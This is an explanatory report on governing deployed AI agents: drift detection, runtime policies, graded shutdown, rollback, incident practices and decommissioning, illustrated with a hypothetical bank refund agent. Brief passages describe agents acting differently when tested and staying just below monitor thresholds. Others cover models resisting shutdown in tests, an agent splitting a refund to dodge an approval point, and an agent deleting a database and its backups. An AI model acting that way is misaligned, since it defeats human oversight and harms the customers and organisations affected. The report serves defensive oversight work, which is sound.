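A real change in the figures may come from data drift, a change in the cases the agent receives, rather than from a fault in the agent. Suppose refunds make up 30% of calls in cases of duplicate charges and 5% in all others. A hotel chain then bills many guests twice, and duplicate charges grow from 20% to 60% of the agent's calls. The overall share of refunds rises from 10% to 20% through data drift alone. The bank can recognise this by comparing the share of refunds within each type of case over time and by rerunning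 a fixed set of old cases.

Apparent drift sometimes comes from the measuring equipment. *ProbeID* (2026) tracked the behaviour of tools that agents use and at first counted ten that had changed after 69 days. It then excluded three, including one whose result had changed because of the computer taking the measurements.

### Why limits on single steps miss drift

Suppose every refund in the business-card programme is $80. Each is below the $100 approval limit, so the payment system accepts it automatically. If the number of refunds doubles from 50 to 100 a week, weekly spending rises from $4,000 to $8,000, but no single payment breaks a rule. A cap on the total refund for one charge wouldn't help if each payment relates to a different charge.

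The bank could add a weekly cap, but it would need to know what a normal week looks like. A $10,000 cap would miss the doubling, and a $5,000 cap could block legitimate refunds after a holiday.

### The cost of false alarms

If a bank tests 200 stable agents every week at the 5% level, it should expect about ten false alarms a week, or 520 a year. If two more agents drift in one week and the test catches both, only two of the 12 or so alarms will be genuine. At three hours each, investigating them would take nearly all of one employee's week, and an employee who usually finds nothing may stop looking carefully.

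The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each agent then has a 0.025% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm in a given week is at most 5%. But the critical value rises from 5.99 to 16.6, so the bank would need 175 calls instead of 64 to detect the refund agent's shift. An agent that makes few calls could therefore drift for weeks before the test detected it.

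Testing one agent repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. After a year of weekly tests at the 5% level, a stable agent has a 93% chance of triggering at least one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating the whole series of tests as one problem, with a threshold that limits false alarms while the agent behaves as it did in the reference period but still detects real changes quickly.

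A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detection rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A rule that adds up small deviations over time caught six of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama and one of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 with Llama, but it also raised false alarms in six of the 12 stable dialogues. With Gemma, it caught 16 and raised false alarms in three of the 12. The bank should therefore recalibrate its thresholds whenever it changes the refund agent's model.

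Detectors can also perform better on invented data than in use. In a test on 100 hand-written prompts, the detector in *Nautilus Compass* (2026) ranked a random drifting prompt above a random normal one 92% of the time. Its developers warn that real prompts may differ.

### Policies on paths

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes judging each action in light of the steps before it. Before an agent acts, a policy engine outside the agent receives the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action, and a shared record of what the organisation's agents have done. Each policy then returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would violate that policy.

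When the refund agent tries to email a hotel, a policy against leaks could score the email by dividing the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the maximum rating of 5. The email would score 0.8 if the agent has read the customer's card history, rated 4, and 0.2 if it has read only the booking, rated 1. An ordinary access rule would treat both emails the same.

The engine combines the policies' scores, πⱼ, into one:

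*v* = 1 − Π(1 − πⱼ).

Two policies with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, which is the chance of violating at least one of them if the violations are independent. With 20 policies that each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and advise organisations to run new policies without enforcement at first. They would have an organisation limit the expected number of violations across all its agents, then get as much useful work done as it can within that limit, because an engine judged only on violations would do best by blocking everything.

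The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. The engine's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has calibrated them against actual violations, so a limit on "expected violations" can't yet be taken literally.

Kaptein and colleagues also concede that fixed policies may miss drift if every step scores below the threshold. For example, they could miss the extra $80 refunds because each one belongs to its own short, acceptable path. They suggest tracking how an agent's final scores are distributed over many tasks, but say this still requires a baseline and a way to decide when a change matters.

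### RiskGate

RiskGate, which Marín and Chaudhary designed, does include a baseline. It calculates the KL divergence from that baseline separately for an agent's latest 200 tool calls and its latest 300 transaction outcomes, so someone who keeps one record looking normal may still reveal a change in the other. To set each threshold, it simulates 5,000 samples from the baseline and finds the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. It uses 0.5% for each record to keep the total false alarm rate to 1%. For the refund agent's latest 200 calls, the threshold would be about 0.038 bits, so a shift of 0.068 bits would set off the alarm.

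The KL test can miss repeated payments to one destination. In the paper's example of five $4,800 transfers, the divergence after four is only 0.0018 bits, against a threshold of 0.085. A separate rule blocks the fifth transfer. It applies to three or more payments to the same destination that are each below the approval limit but exceed it together. That rule would catch repeated $80 refunds to one customer, while the KL test would catch 50 extra refunds to different customers. Neither would detect that the agent had begun to pay different customers $80 each instead of $40, because the KL test ignores amounts within a type of call and the rule covers only payments to the same destination.

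RiskGate also combines several safety margins into one index and extends the index's recent trend to predict when it will reach zero. In a worked example about a bank's lending agent, the gap between how often the system blocks minority applicants and how often it blocks others keeps growing. After 300 applications, the index is on course to reach zero in about 1,219 more, but the gap would cross the fairness limit in only about 181. The forecast is late because the index averages the failing margin with healthy ones. A late warning is dangerous, although Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative. RiskGate also tracks each margin separately, and the bank should rely on those figures instead.

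Another part of RiskGate learns which thresholds work best. By default, it penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, which seems to conflict with the paper's position that false alarms are preferable to missed violations.

Marín and Chaudhary haven't measured how often RiskGate detects drift or raises false alarms. They compare its design with the eleven failures in the two-week live study and rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The comparison shows which component might respond to each failure, but not whether it would respond in time.

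### Monitoring a bank's whole inventory

A change in one agent can affect others that use its output. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) therefore turns a bank's model inventory into a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that depends on it. Suppose the refund agent uses the output of a fraud-scoring agent, and a third agent uses the refund agent's output to report refund totals. If the fraud-scoring agent fails a test, the method blocks the other two.

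It also calculates a severity score by taking an agent's own risk score and adding 15 for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. If the reporting agent had a risk score of 5, with one failed agent and one blocked agent upstream, its severity would be 5 + 15 + 5, or 25. The score helps staff see which agents the failure affects most, but doesn't determine which ones to block.

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated an inventory of 17 agents. When a trade-execution agent failed, the method blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. That outcome follows directly from the rule, which blocks every agent that depends on a failed one, so it shows that the code works but not that a real bank would benefit. The rule is crude because it blocks an agent even if the failed one supplies only a minor detail. The dependency graph contains only the dependencies that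 the bank has declared, so it would miss a link between two agents that exchange notes through a shared folder.

The other half of the method, trajectory monitoring, looks for changes in an agent's reasoning. The refund agent might approve the same share of claims as before but start to rely on customers' stories instead of booking records. To detect this, a language-processing model turns the agent's written reasoning on each case into a vector, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together. The monitor then compares the average vector from approved cases, which Narayanan and Nagaraj call the "Golden Path", with the average from the latest 100 live cases:

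*D* = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two averages.

The paper's most useful result is that the threshold for detecting drift must account for the sizes of the samples being compared. For the highest-risk agents, the monitor compares 500 approved cases with 100 live ones. Splitting the approved cases into two halves and measuring the usual distance between them sets the threshold too low, because random variation is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, for the halves and 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012, for the real comparison. This method flagged about 90% of the stable agents in the highest tier, although the intended rate was 5%. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 cases instead solved the problem.

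All ten stable agents stayed below the corrected threshold, and the seven that the researchers had altered exceeded it by factors of 3.3 to 8.3. However, the vectors were synthetic and the alterations large, so the test provides little evidence about gradual drift in real agents. Averaging can also hide changes that cancel out. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached a decision, so Narayanan and Nagaraj treat a shift as a reason for review, not as proof of a fault.

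### Bad baselines and slow drift

If the refund agent already paid too many claims when the bank approved it, that error will be part of the baseline, and an improvement could set off the alarm. Narayanan and Nagaraj require four checks on a baseline: its cases must cover the agent's real work, the reasoning in them must be reasonably consistent, there must be enough cases, and people must review at least 10% of the reasoning samples. These checks help, but reviewers who use the same outdated refund policy as the agent will approve its mistakes. The bank should therefore have other employees decide some cases without seeing the agent's answers.

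A good baseline also becomes outdated, but updating it too readily can hide slow drift. Suppose weekly refunds start at 50 and rise by 2% a week. They double in 35 weeks, but each week adds only one or two refunds, while the count ordinarily varies by seven or more. A bank that compared each week with the few before it would probably never notice the rise. If it kept the original baseline, the count would pass 71 in about week 18. That threshold is three standard deviations above 50, a common limit for an alarm.

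*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends fixed limits when normal behaviour is stable and adaptive limits, based on a recent window, when some drift is natural. The bank can use both, with the recent window to detect sudden changes and the original baseline to detect slow ones. Staff should be able to trace any large difference from that baseline to changes the bank approved.

Wang and colleagues also guard against careless renewal by accepting a new baseline only if the agent's declared change of goal matches its behaviour and the external context. This would stop an agent from escaping an alarm by announcing a new goal, but it wouldn't help with a gradual change under the same goal.

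### AI judges that change

Some behaviour is hard to count, such as whether an email misled a customer, so an organisation may use an AI judge to read transcripts and rate them. If the judge's developer updates it, the ratings can change even though the agent hasn't. Suppose the share of transcripts that the judge flags rises from 3% to 6% after an update. The organisation can have the updated judge rate the old transcripts again. If it flags 6% of those too, the rise probably comes from the change in the judge rather than a change in the agent.

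The model that turns reasoning into vectors poses the same problem. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend keeping it on a fixed version and recalculating every baseline after an update. When the model behind an agent changes, they would discard that agent's baseline and suspend the agent until it passes new tests. This is cautious, but if a bank ran 50 agents on the same rented model, a change to that model would suspend all 50 at once.

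Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same score. This works well for counting refunds but less well for deciding whether an email was misleading.

Using several judges doesn't guarantee reliable ratings. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), three AI judges agreed on 92.4% of labels for agents' first violations, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.045 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was low because nearly all the labels were the same. Two judges who each randomly chose the common label 96% of the time would also agree in about 92% of cases. The bank should therefore check its judges on a set of transcripts that includes many known violations.

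### Agents that behave differently when tested

Rerunning old cases reveals drift only if the agent treats them like live ones, and models have sometimes detected that they were being tested. A refund agent that checked booking records in tests but not in live work would pass every test. The bank could place test claims in the ordinary queue, set the payment system to withhold the money, and compare the agent's checks on those claims with its checks on similar live ones. A large difference would be a warning sign, though the live cases might just be harder.

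Monitoring live work can also miss drift, because an agent that knows what the monitor measures could stay just below the threshold. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan around their monitors, but they call this assumption fragile for agents with long-term memory and access to their own scores. They suggest simulating an agent's next few steps before allowing the current one, but nobody has yet shown that this works reliably. Marín and Chaudhary, and Narayanan and Nagaraj, also leave open the problem of an attacker who knows the thresholds.

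Sensible precautions for the refund agent are to keep the thresholds where it can't read them and to have employees review random cases that raised no alarm.

### Metrics and thresholds in the frameworks

The official frameworks call for monitoring or baselines but mostly leave organisations to set the numerical limits. UALM, a research proposal for hospitals, does set a 15% limit, but it applies to agents' settings rather than their behaviour.

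The monitoring proposals are more specific:

| Proposal | What it compares | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Events, tool use and measures such as response time, separately for each goal | Adapts to past variation |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Each proposed action, given the path so far | The organisation's choice |
| Marín and Chaudhary | Latest 200 tool calls and 300 transaction outcomes | 1% false alarms across both, then adjusted by learning |
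| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Average reasoning in the latest 100 cases | 5%, 1% and 10% false alarms for the high, middle and low risk tiers |

These defaults are design choices, and no test on live agents supports them. The false alarm rates in the last row don't follow the order of risk, since the lowest tier has the highest rate.

Among official instruments, the FDA's change control plans are the best model, because a manufacturer must describe its tests before it makes a change. Before its refund agent goes live, a bank could likewise write down the measure, the sample size, the threshold and the name of the person who will investigate. Without a threshold set in advance, a manager who sees a divergence of 0.047 could simply decide that it is acceptable.

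## Approving, stopping and retiring agents

If the refund agent exceeds its drift threshold, the alarm may be false, and switching the agent off would leave employees to handle 10,000 requests a month. But if the agent has changed, each hour of delay could bring more wrong payments. Most frameworks therefore escalate the response in stages, from closer supervision to retirement.

### Graded responses

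In rough order of severity, an organisation can:

- add approval points, so that people decide more of the cases
- narrow the agent's permissions, for example by lowering its payment limit
- shut down part of its work
- shut it down completely
- decommission it, which means retiring it for good along with its credentials, memory, scheduled jobs and sub-agents

After a shutdown, the organisation also has to investigate the cause and roll back (reverse) whatever it can of the agent's actions.

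NIST's 2023 text requires a way to disengage or deactivate a system, and the Berkeley profile adds graded responses. According to PPC Land, a shutdown should start automatically if an agent opens data outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold, and should be partial or complete depending on the severity of the problem. The organisation can also withdraw individual capabilities. Manual shutdown remains a last resort, and before reactivating the agent, the organisation must find the root cause and decide what needs fixing.

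Automatic triggers matter because agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, as participants in a NIST workshop warned (MeriTalk). If a fault made the refund agent pay $199 every ten seconds, an engineer who took half an hour to respond would stop it after 180 payments, or $35,820. A rule that froze payments after 20 refunds in ten minutes would limit the loss to $3,980. The agent normally handles about 14 requests an hour, so the rule would almost never stop legitimate work.

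Stopping too much is also a risk. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations which can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing.

The same choices arise for single actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system for controlling agents as they work, which can pause an action, defer it, or escalate it to a person. That person can grant a narrower permission, such as approving $80 of a $300 refund. If time runs out on a deferred action, the system can roll it back. The bank should have a similar rule for unanswered requests, so that silence never counts as approval.

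### From the alarm to a restart

For the refund agent, the response might go as follows:

1. The harness automatically lowers the agent's approval limit from $200 to $50. Nobody has to decide this on Monday, because the head of the card business, who owns the risk, agreed to the rule before launch.
2. A monitoring analyst reads recent cases and reruns old ones. She finds that the agent checks the hotel's booking record in only 70% of disputed stays, down from 98% when the bank approved it.
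3. The agent's product manager orders a partial shutdown. The payment system rejects the agent's refunds for disputed stays, and employees take over those cases. The agent still refunds exact duplicate charges.
4. That afternoon, the analyst discovers that the agent has also emailed a customer's card history to a hotel. The security manager on duty orders a full shutdown. The payment and email systems refuse the agent's credentials, and staff stop its sub-agents and its nightly job.
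5. An incident team copies the agent's memory and logs before anyone changes them. It traces both faults to one stored note. A hotel clerk had innocently asked for "recent card activity" to settle a dispute, and the agent had concluded that sending it made the booking check unnecessary.
6. The product manager has the note removed and the wrong refunds reversed where possible. The bank's privacy officer decides which customers to tell about the disclosure.
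7. Validators who didn't build the agent test the repair. The head of the card business then decides whether to restart it, and at first lets it only draft decisions for employees.

The partial shutdown creates much less work for employees than the full one. If disputed stays make up a fifth of requests and each request takes an employee ten minutes, the partial shutdown adds about 11 hours of work a day, compared with about 56 for a full shutdown.

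The security manager needs the authority to stop the agent without the product manager's consent, because a product manager with a backlog to clear has a reason to wait for more evidence before stopping it. Restarting the agent should require a more senior decision than stopping it, because a mistaken stop mostly causes delay, while a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm.

### What the bank can undo

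According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the harness can always roll an agent's context back to an earlier point, but the changes the agent has made in the world can be only partly reversed. For example, the bank can delete the clerk's request from the agent's memory, but the hotel will still have the customer's card history.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, sorts actions into three classes. Undoing a reversible action removes all its effects, as when a user clears a draft. A compensatable action has a lasting effect, but a second action can offset it, as when a message cancels an earlier notification. Nobody can restore the earlier state after an irreversible action.

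| Action by the refund agent | Class | What the bank can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Reversible | Delete the draft |
| Credit a customer's account | Compensatable at first | Take back the credit, if she hasn't spent it |
| Tell a customer that her claim has failed | Compensatable in part | Send a correction, though she may already have missed a bill |
| Send a card history to a hotel | Irreversible | Ask the hotel to delete it |
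| Delete a case record | Depends on the backups | Restore a copy that the agent couldn't reach |

An action's class can depend on its timing as well as its type. *Task-State Governance* treats a completed financial settlement as irreversible, so a payment that the bank can cancel at noon may be impossible to cancel by evening. The class can also depend on the agent's permissions. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

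Disclosure is easy to overlook because it may change nothing in the bank's own systems, so *Can You Undo It?* (2026) explicitly includes it in a scheme for declaring how reversible each tool call is. The bank should make these declarations itself. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* notes that the protocol warns against trusting labels from an untrusted source.

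Software can automate some of the compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs every tool call and pairs tools with compensating actions. When something fails, it works through the log and runs the matching action for each call. It treats any tool without a matching action as having no side effects. That default is dangerous for the refund agent because a sent email cannot be undone, so a rollback could finish without any sign that the card history had been emailed outside the bank. It would be safer to treat every unmatched tool as irreversible until someone has classified it.

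Before an agent acts, *POLAR* (2026) searches for a series of steps that would reverse the proposed tool call. *Can You Undo It?* explains that *POLAR* rejects the call if its reversibility is too low. The tested version doesn't simulate the complete state that would follow the action, so it could approve a credit without accounting for the customer spending the money.

Rollback can also create new errors. If the harness returns the agent to a point before it refunded a customer, the agent may find an open case with no refund recorded and pay her again. According to *Can You Undo It?*, a system called ACRFence addresses this by recording irreversible effects separately and using that record to restrict what the agent may retry.

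### Where approval points belong

The five-country guidance, as quoted by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, advises organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For approval points, this means a person should decide immediately before an action the bank can't undo. A person asked at the start of a case wouldn't know what the refund agent's email to the hotel would contain, and by the end the agent would already have sent it.

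The employee should see the exact message and its attachments, and her approval should cover only that version. If the agent then adds a card history, the email system should require new approval. Drafts need no approval, and small credits need little, since the bank can usually recover them or afford the loss. A flat $200 limit is therefore incomplete, because it would stop a $250 credit that the bank could reverse the next day but not an email that discloses a customer's medical payments.

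### The Stanford criticism of the Berkeley profile

A March 2026 commentary from Stanford Law School criticises the Berkeley profile's controls for assuming that agents work in separate steps, that there is only one agent to stop, and that permissions stay fixed. It also calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agentic AI and agrees that organisations should treat agents as untrusted. The commentary promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls as the remedy but reports no test of them.

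Map 3.5 of the profile recommends human checkpoints after a certain period of unsupervised activity, after a certain number of calls to other systems, or when a request falls outside an agreed scope. Stanford Law School objects that the consequential decision may come before the threshold. If the bank set a checkpoint at 15 tool calls and the refund agent emailed the card history on the ninth, the employee would not see the email until six calls after it was sent.

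This criticism is fair for thresholds based on time or call counts, but less so for the third trigger, because the harness can hold an out-of-scope request until a person has decided. PPC Land also describes checks elsewhere in the profile that happen before an agent acts, including human approval for external communications and validation of the agent's plan. Checking the plan is not enough, since "email the hotel" could be a sensible plan even if the email has a harmful attachment. Approval of the email itself would have prevented the disclosure.

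Each tool request an agent makes passes through the harness, which can stop it there. The commentary therefore goes too far in claiming that agents don't act in discrete steps where someone could insert a checkpoint. Its preferred control, human authorisation before specified sensitive actions, depends on such checkpoints.

Prior approval takes staff time and delays decisions, which the commentary doesn't discuss. If an employee spent four minutes on each of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly requests, approvals would take 667 hours a month, or about four full-time jobs. Customers would also wait overnight for refunds they now get in minutes.

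Reviewers may get tired as well. PPC Land mentions the profile's concern about decision fatigue but gives no measurements, so these figures are hypothetical. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 requests would lead to a wrong payment, and 30 of those 50 are among the 1,500 riskiest requests. If employees review everything and catch 40% of the errors, they stop 20. If they review only the riskiest requests, with enough time to catch 90% of the errors there, they stop 27 in 100 hours of work. Reviewing everything would stop more errors only if employees caught more than 54% of them. The bank can estimate its own rates by adding test requests that employees should reject.

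Count-based checkpoints are still useful as a second layer because they can catch a long series of small actions that nobody would examine individually, such as 50 refunds of $80. A single disclosure, however, requires prior approval or a block.

Stanford Law School makes a stronger argument about sub-agents. It argues that the profile's shutdown provisions treat the system as a single entity, although stopping a parent agent does not recall the sub-agents it has started or the keys it has given them. PPC Land's account includes partial and complete shutdown, and recommends dividing tasks so that one compromised agent does less damage, but doesn't mention recalling sub-agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the NIST workshop reached a similar conclusion, that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many tools and that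 containment based on permissions needs more work.

Engineers can solve much of this in the harness. The refund agent's receipt reader could hold a permission that lasts one minute and renews only while the main agent has authority to work. When the bank stops the main agent, the receipt reader loses access within a minute, even if nobody remembers it exists. A receipt reader on a supplier's computers may keep running, but it can no longer open the bank's files. Because some models have resisted shutdown in tests, these measures must work without the agent's cooperation.

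The last criticism is that role-based permissions are too static for agents, whose scope can expand and contract as they work, as the profile acknowledges in Map 3.3. But the profile also recommends withdrawing capabilities in response to triggers, so its permissions aren't entirely fixed. And an organisation doesn't have to provide a new tool just because an agent chooses it. The commentary recommends lists of allowed actions and a dry run that compares intended actions with approved ones, both of which require someone to define the approved scope in advance.

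A sensible arrangement sets a fixed limit on the permissions an agent can have and grants temporary permissions within that limit. The refund agent might be eligible to read card histories but able to open only the one for its current case.

### The October 2026 incident practices

The joint guide that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October applies incident response, a long-established part of computer security, to agents that exceed their limits. National Law Review describes its ten voluntary practices in five phases:

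| Phase | Practices | What organisations should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Restrict access, build ways to stop agents, run drills and assess the risks before work begins |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Define each agent's boundaries, monitor its behaviour and test the monitors against attack |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence, stop affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
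| Recover | 7 | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8 to 10 | Notify affected parties, report to government and share information with the public |

One detection method is a canary, a decoy that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. The bank could create a false customer file and raise an alarm whenever an agent opened it. Loss of monitoring can itself be a reason to stop an agent. A refund agent, for example, shouldn't keep paying out money all weekend while its monitor is broken. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guide calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

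The guide recommends preserving environments, logs and even rejected tool calls as far as an investigation needs them, but it also favours single-use environments, which are normally deleted after a run. A shutdown should therefore freeze the environment before anything deletes it. National Law Review adds that companies should reconcile keeping these records with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident happens.

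The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and CISA singled out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA. Deployers can also use the practices, but a bank would need to adapt them. For example, it can preserve the refund agent's memory and logs, but not the weights of a model it rents.

### Control incidents, near-misses and "uninstructed" actions

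Under the guide, a control incident is a significant, uninstructed action that compromises an explicit or implicit policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) explains that NIST's main incident-response guidance is for cybersecurity incidents, in which an AI system may be the victim or target. In a control incident, by contrast, the agent is the source of the harm.

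"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If the refund agent split a $300 refund into two payments to avoid the approval point, that would probably be a control incident. If the payment system rejected the second payment, it might be a near-miss. If a fraudster's message had told the agent to split the refund, it would be an attack instead.

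The disclosed card history is harder to classify. The clerk asked for it, but she was neither the operator nor an adversary, so on a literal reading the agent's action was uninstructed. It would then be a control incident if the disclosure was significant and the bank's privacy policy helped define the task's scope. If the clerk had been collecting card data to sell, she would have been an adversary, and the same email would have counted as instructed.

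Investigators may need days to find out which it was. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which argues that the distinction is hard to apply because investigators often don't know an agent's intent during an incident, when they have only an identity, its permissions and a record of actions. BeyondTrust sells identity management products, but the point is sound. The bank should stop the emails and revoke access first, and classify the incident later.

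The category still matters for the repair, because an attack calls for better defences against hostile messages, while an uninstructed action calls for changes to the agent's task, training or limits. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its main guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended harm.

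### Conditions for resuming work

Practice 7 requires more than fixing the immediate fault. According to National Law Review, organisations should:

- rebuild from verified copies of the model, harness and tool settings
- repair or report any weakness the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident
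- document the decision to resume and the residual risk

Senior leadership must be satisfied with the level of risk before work restarts. This matches the decision by the head of the card business in the refund case. For incidents during training, recovery also must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. If developers rewarded a model for producing logs that raised no alarm, it might learn to hide the problem.

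The bank can replay the incident, as suggested, in two ways. It can feed the recorded actions to the new monitor to see whether the monitor would have stopped the email. To find out whether the agent would still send the email, the bank must run the agent through the incident several times. If the old fault appears in 20% of runs, ten independent replays have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. Neither test checks for other faults, so a gradual restart is still worthwhile.

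### Outside victims and identity records

In TechRadar, the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, objects that the guide was written for laboratories, although many of their incidents harmed others. By his own count, about half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. These outside organisations were not training or evaluating an agent, so they are not part of the guide's named audience.

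The guide recommends notifying every party whose systems an agent compromised, even those that weren't the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their responders. But an organisation that waits for such a notice may find that its evidence has gone. The Mitiga executive notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. That would leave six days to save the earliest records. Victims also can't count on detecting a breach themselves. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach after its own incidents hadn't detected the activity.

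The guide only partly addresses his other objection, that its monitoring omits identity records. It refers, as ExecutiveGov notes, to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, but protecting a token from theft does not create a record of what an authorised agent did with it.

The advice on revocation also leaves a gap, because Practice 6.4 covers credentials "under the organization's control". A laboratory can disable its own keys, but a bank has to revoke any access it granted to the agent. A deployer can act on most of the Mitiga executive's advice with logs and account controls it already has.

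### A decommissioning checklist

Retirement differs from shutdown because nobody intends to bring the agent back, and staff may soon forget what it could access. The checklist combines items from several frameworks. Many of these items come from provisions on incidents or everyday access, so a bank that retires an agent without an incident has to apply them deliberately.

| Item | For the refund agent | Where it appears |
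|---|---|---|
| Confirm the owner and list everything that depends on the agent | The head of the card business signs the retirement, and staff find the reports that use its refund totals | NIST's inventory and retirement provisions; UALM's registry |
| Transfer unfinished work | Employees take over open disputes | NIST's rule that retirement must not increase risk; IMDA's advice on keeping basic skills |
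| Save the necessary records | Keep logs of payments and messages for a set period | October guide, for incidents; Berkeley profile, on limits for keeping logs |
| Revoke credentials and delegated access | Disable its accounts and tokens for the ledger, payments and email | UALM; October guide, for incidents |
| End scheduled jobs and hidden routes back | Remove the nightly dispute check and any automatic links to other systems | October guide, for incidents; the Mitiga executive's recommendations |
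| Stop sub-agents | Shut down the receipt reader and the fraud checker, including copies at suppliers | Stanford commentary's controls on communication between agents; October guide's pause of similar agents |
| Remove or archive memory | Clear customer notes, including those in shared folders | UALM's limits on how long agents keep information |
| Check that nothing still works | Try the old credentials and watch for activity | October guide's tests of containment, adapted from restart to retirement |

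PPC Land says that the Berkeley profile covers decommissioning and shutdown extensively, but describes only shutdown measures. UALM is more explicit about retirement, but its target for revoking credentials, a median of 14 days, is too slow for an agent that handles money. The refund agent could process about 4,700 requests in 14 days, and a median target allows half of all retirements to take longer.

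The order of the steps matters because if the bank deletes the harness first, it may lose the only list of sub-agents and scheduled jobs. If it deletes the memory before saving the necessary records, it may be unable to answer a customer who disputes a refusal six months later. Saul recommends cataloguing an agent's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before any incident, and the same list would make retirement much faster.

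The bank should also keep watching the retired agent's accounts for a month or two. A login attempt after retirement might come from a forgotten job, a sub-agent at a supplier or an attacker with an old key.

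## Whether the frameworks are used and whether they work

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed IT and security professionals in January, and only 21% said their organisation had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

An organisation can adopt a framework without carrying out its controls, or carry them out without preventing much harm. Surveys give some idea of how common the controls are. Incident reports from AI developers show where the developers lacked controls or had switched them off. Most of the evidence that controls reduce harm comes from the developers' own tests of single safeguards.

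### Adoption surveys

In the online survey, 65% of the 418 respondents, who came from organisations of various sizes and locations, reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

IT Brew describes these as incidents resulting in data exposure, disruption and financial losses, as if each had all three effects. The Alliance's figures are 61% for data exposure, 43% for disruption and 35% for financial losses. If these are shares of the respondents who had an incident, about 23% of all respondents lost money (0.65 × 0.35). The announcement doesn't define an incident, so a leaked customer list and a half-hour outage may count the same. It also reports that nobody had an incident without a material effect on the business,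 which is surprising and may mean respondents remembered only the serious cases.

A second survey from the Alliance, published five days earlier and commissioned by Zenity, another security vendor, gave a lower figure. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53% of organisations had agents exceed their permissions. If both surveys had about 400 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 18 percentage points, so the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded or who answered them.

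The answers about visibility are more useful because they partly contradict each other. In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents were confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year, so at least half were confident despite such a discovery. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that confidence, since 68% of the organisations surveyed couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. A bank in that position couldn't build a baseline for its refund agent, because it wouldn't know which payments the agent had made.

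Many organisations also respond weakly when an agent exceeds its scope. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 38% require human approval for the action, 24% require a log entry and 11% block it automatically. Only about half therefore reported a response that could stop an action such as a wrong payment, since a log entry only records it.

Of the respondents, 66% said they had clear guardrails for agents. About the same share had had an incident, so at least 31% had both. This overlap doesn't show that guardrails fail, because some companies may have written them after an incident, and companies with many agents have both more reason to write rules and more chances for something to go wrong. None of these figures show how many organisations follow the NIST framework, the Berkeley profile or IMDA's framework.

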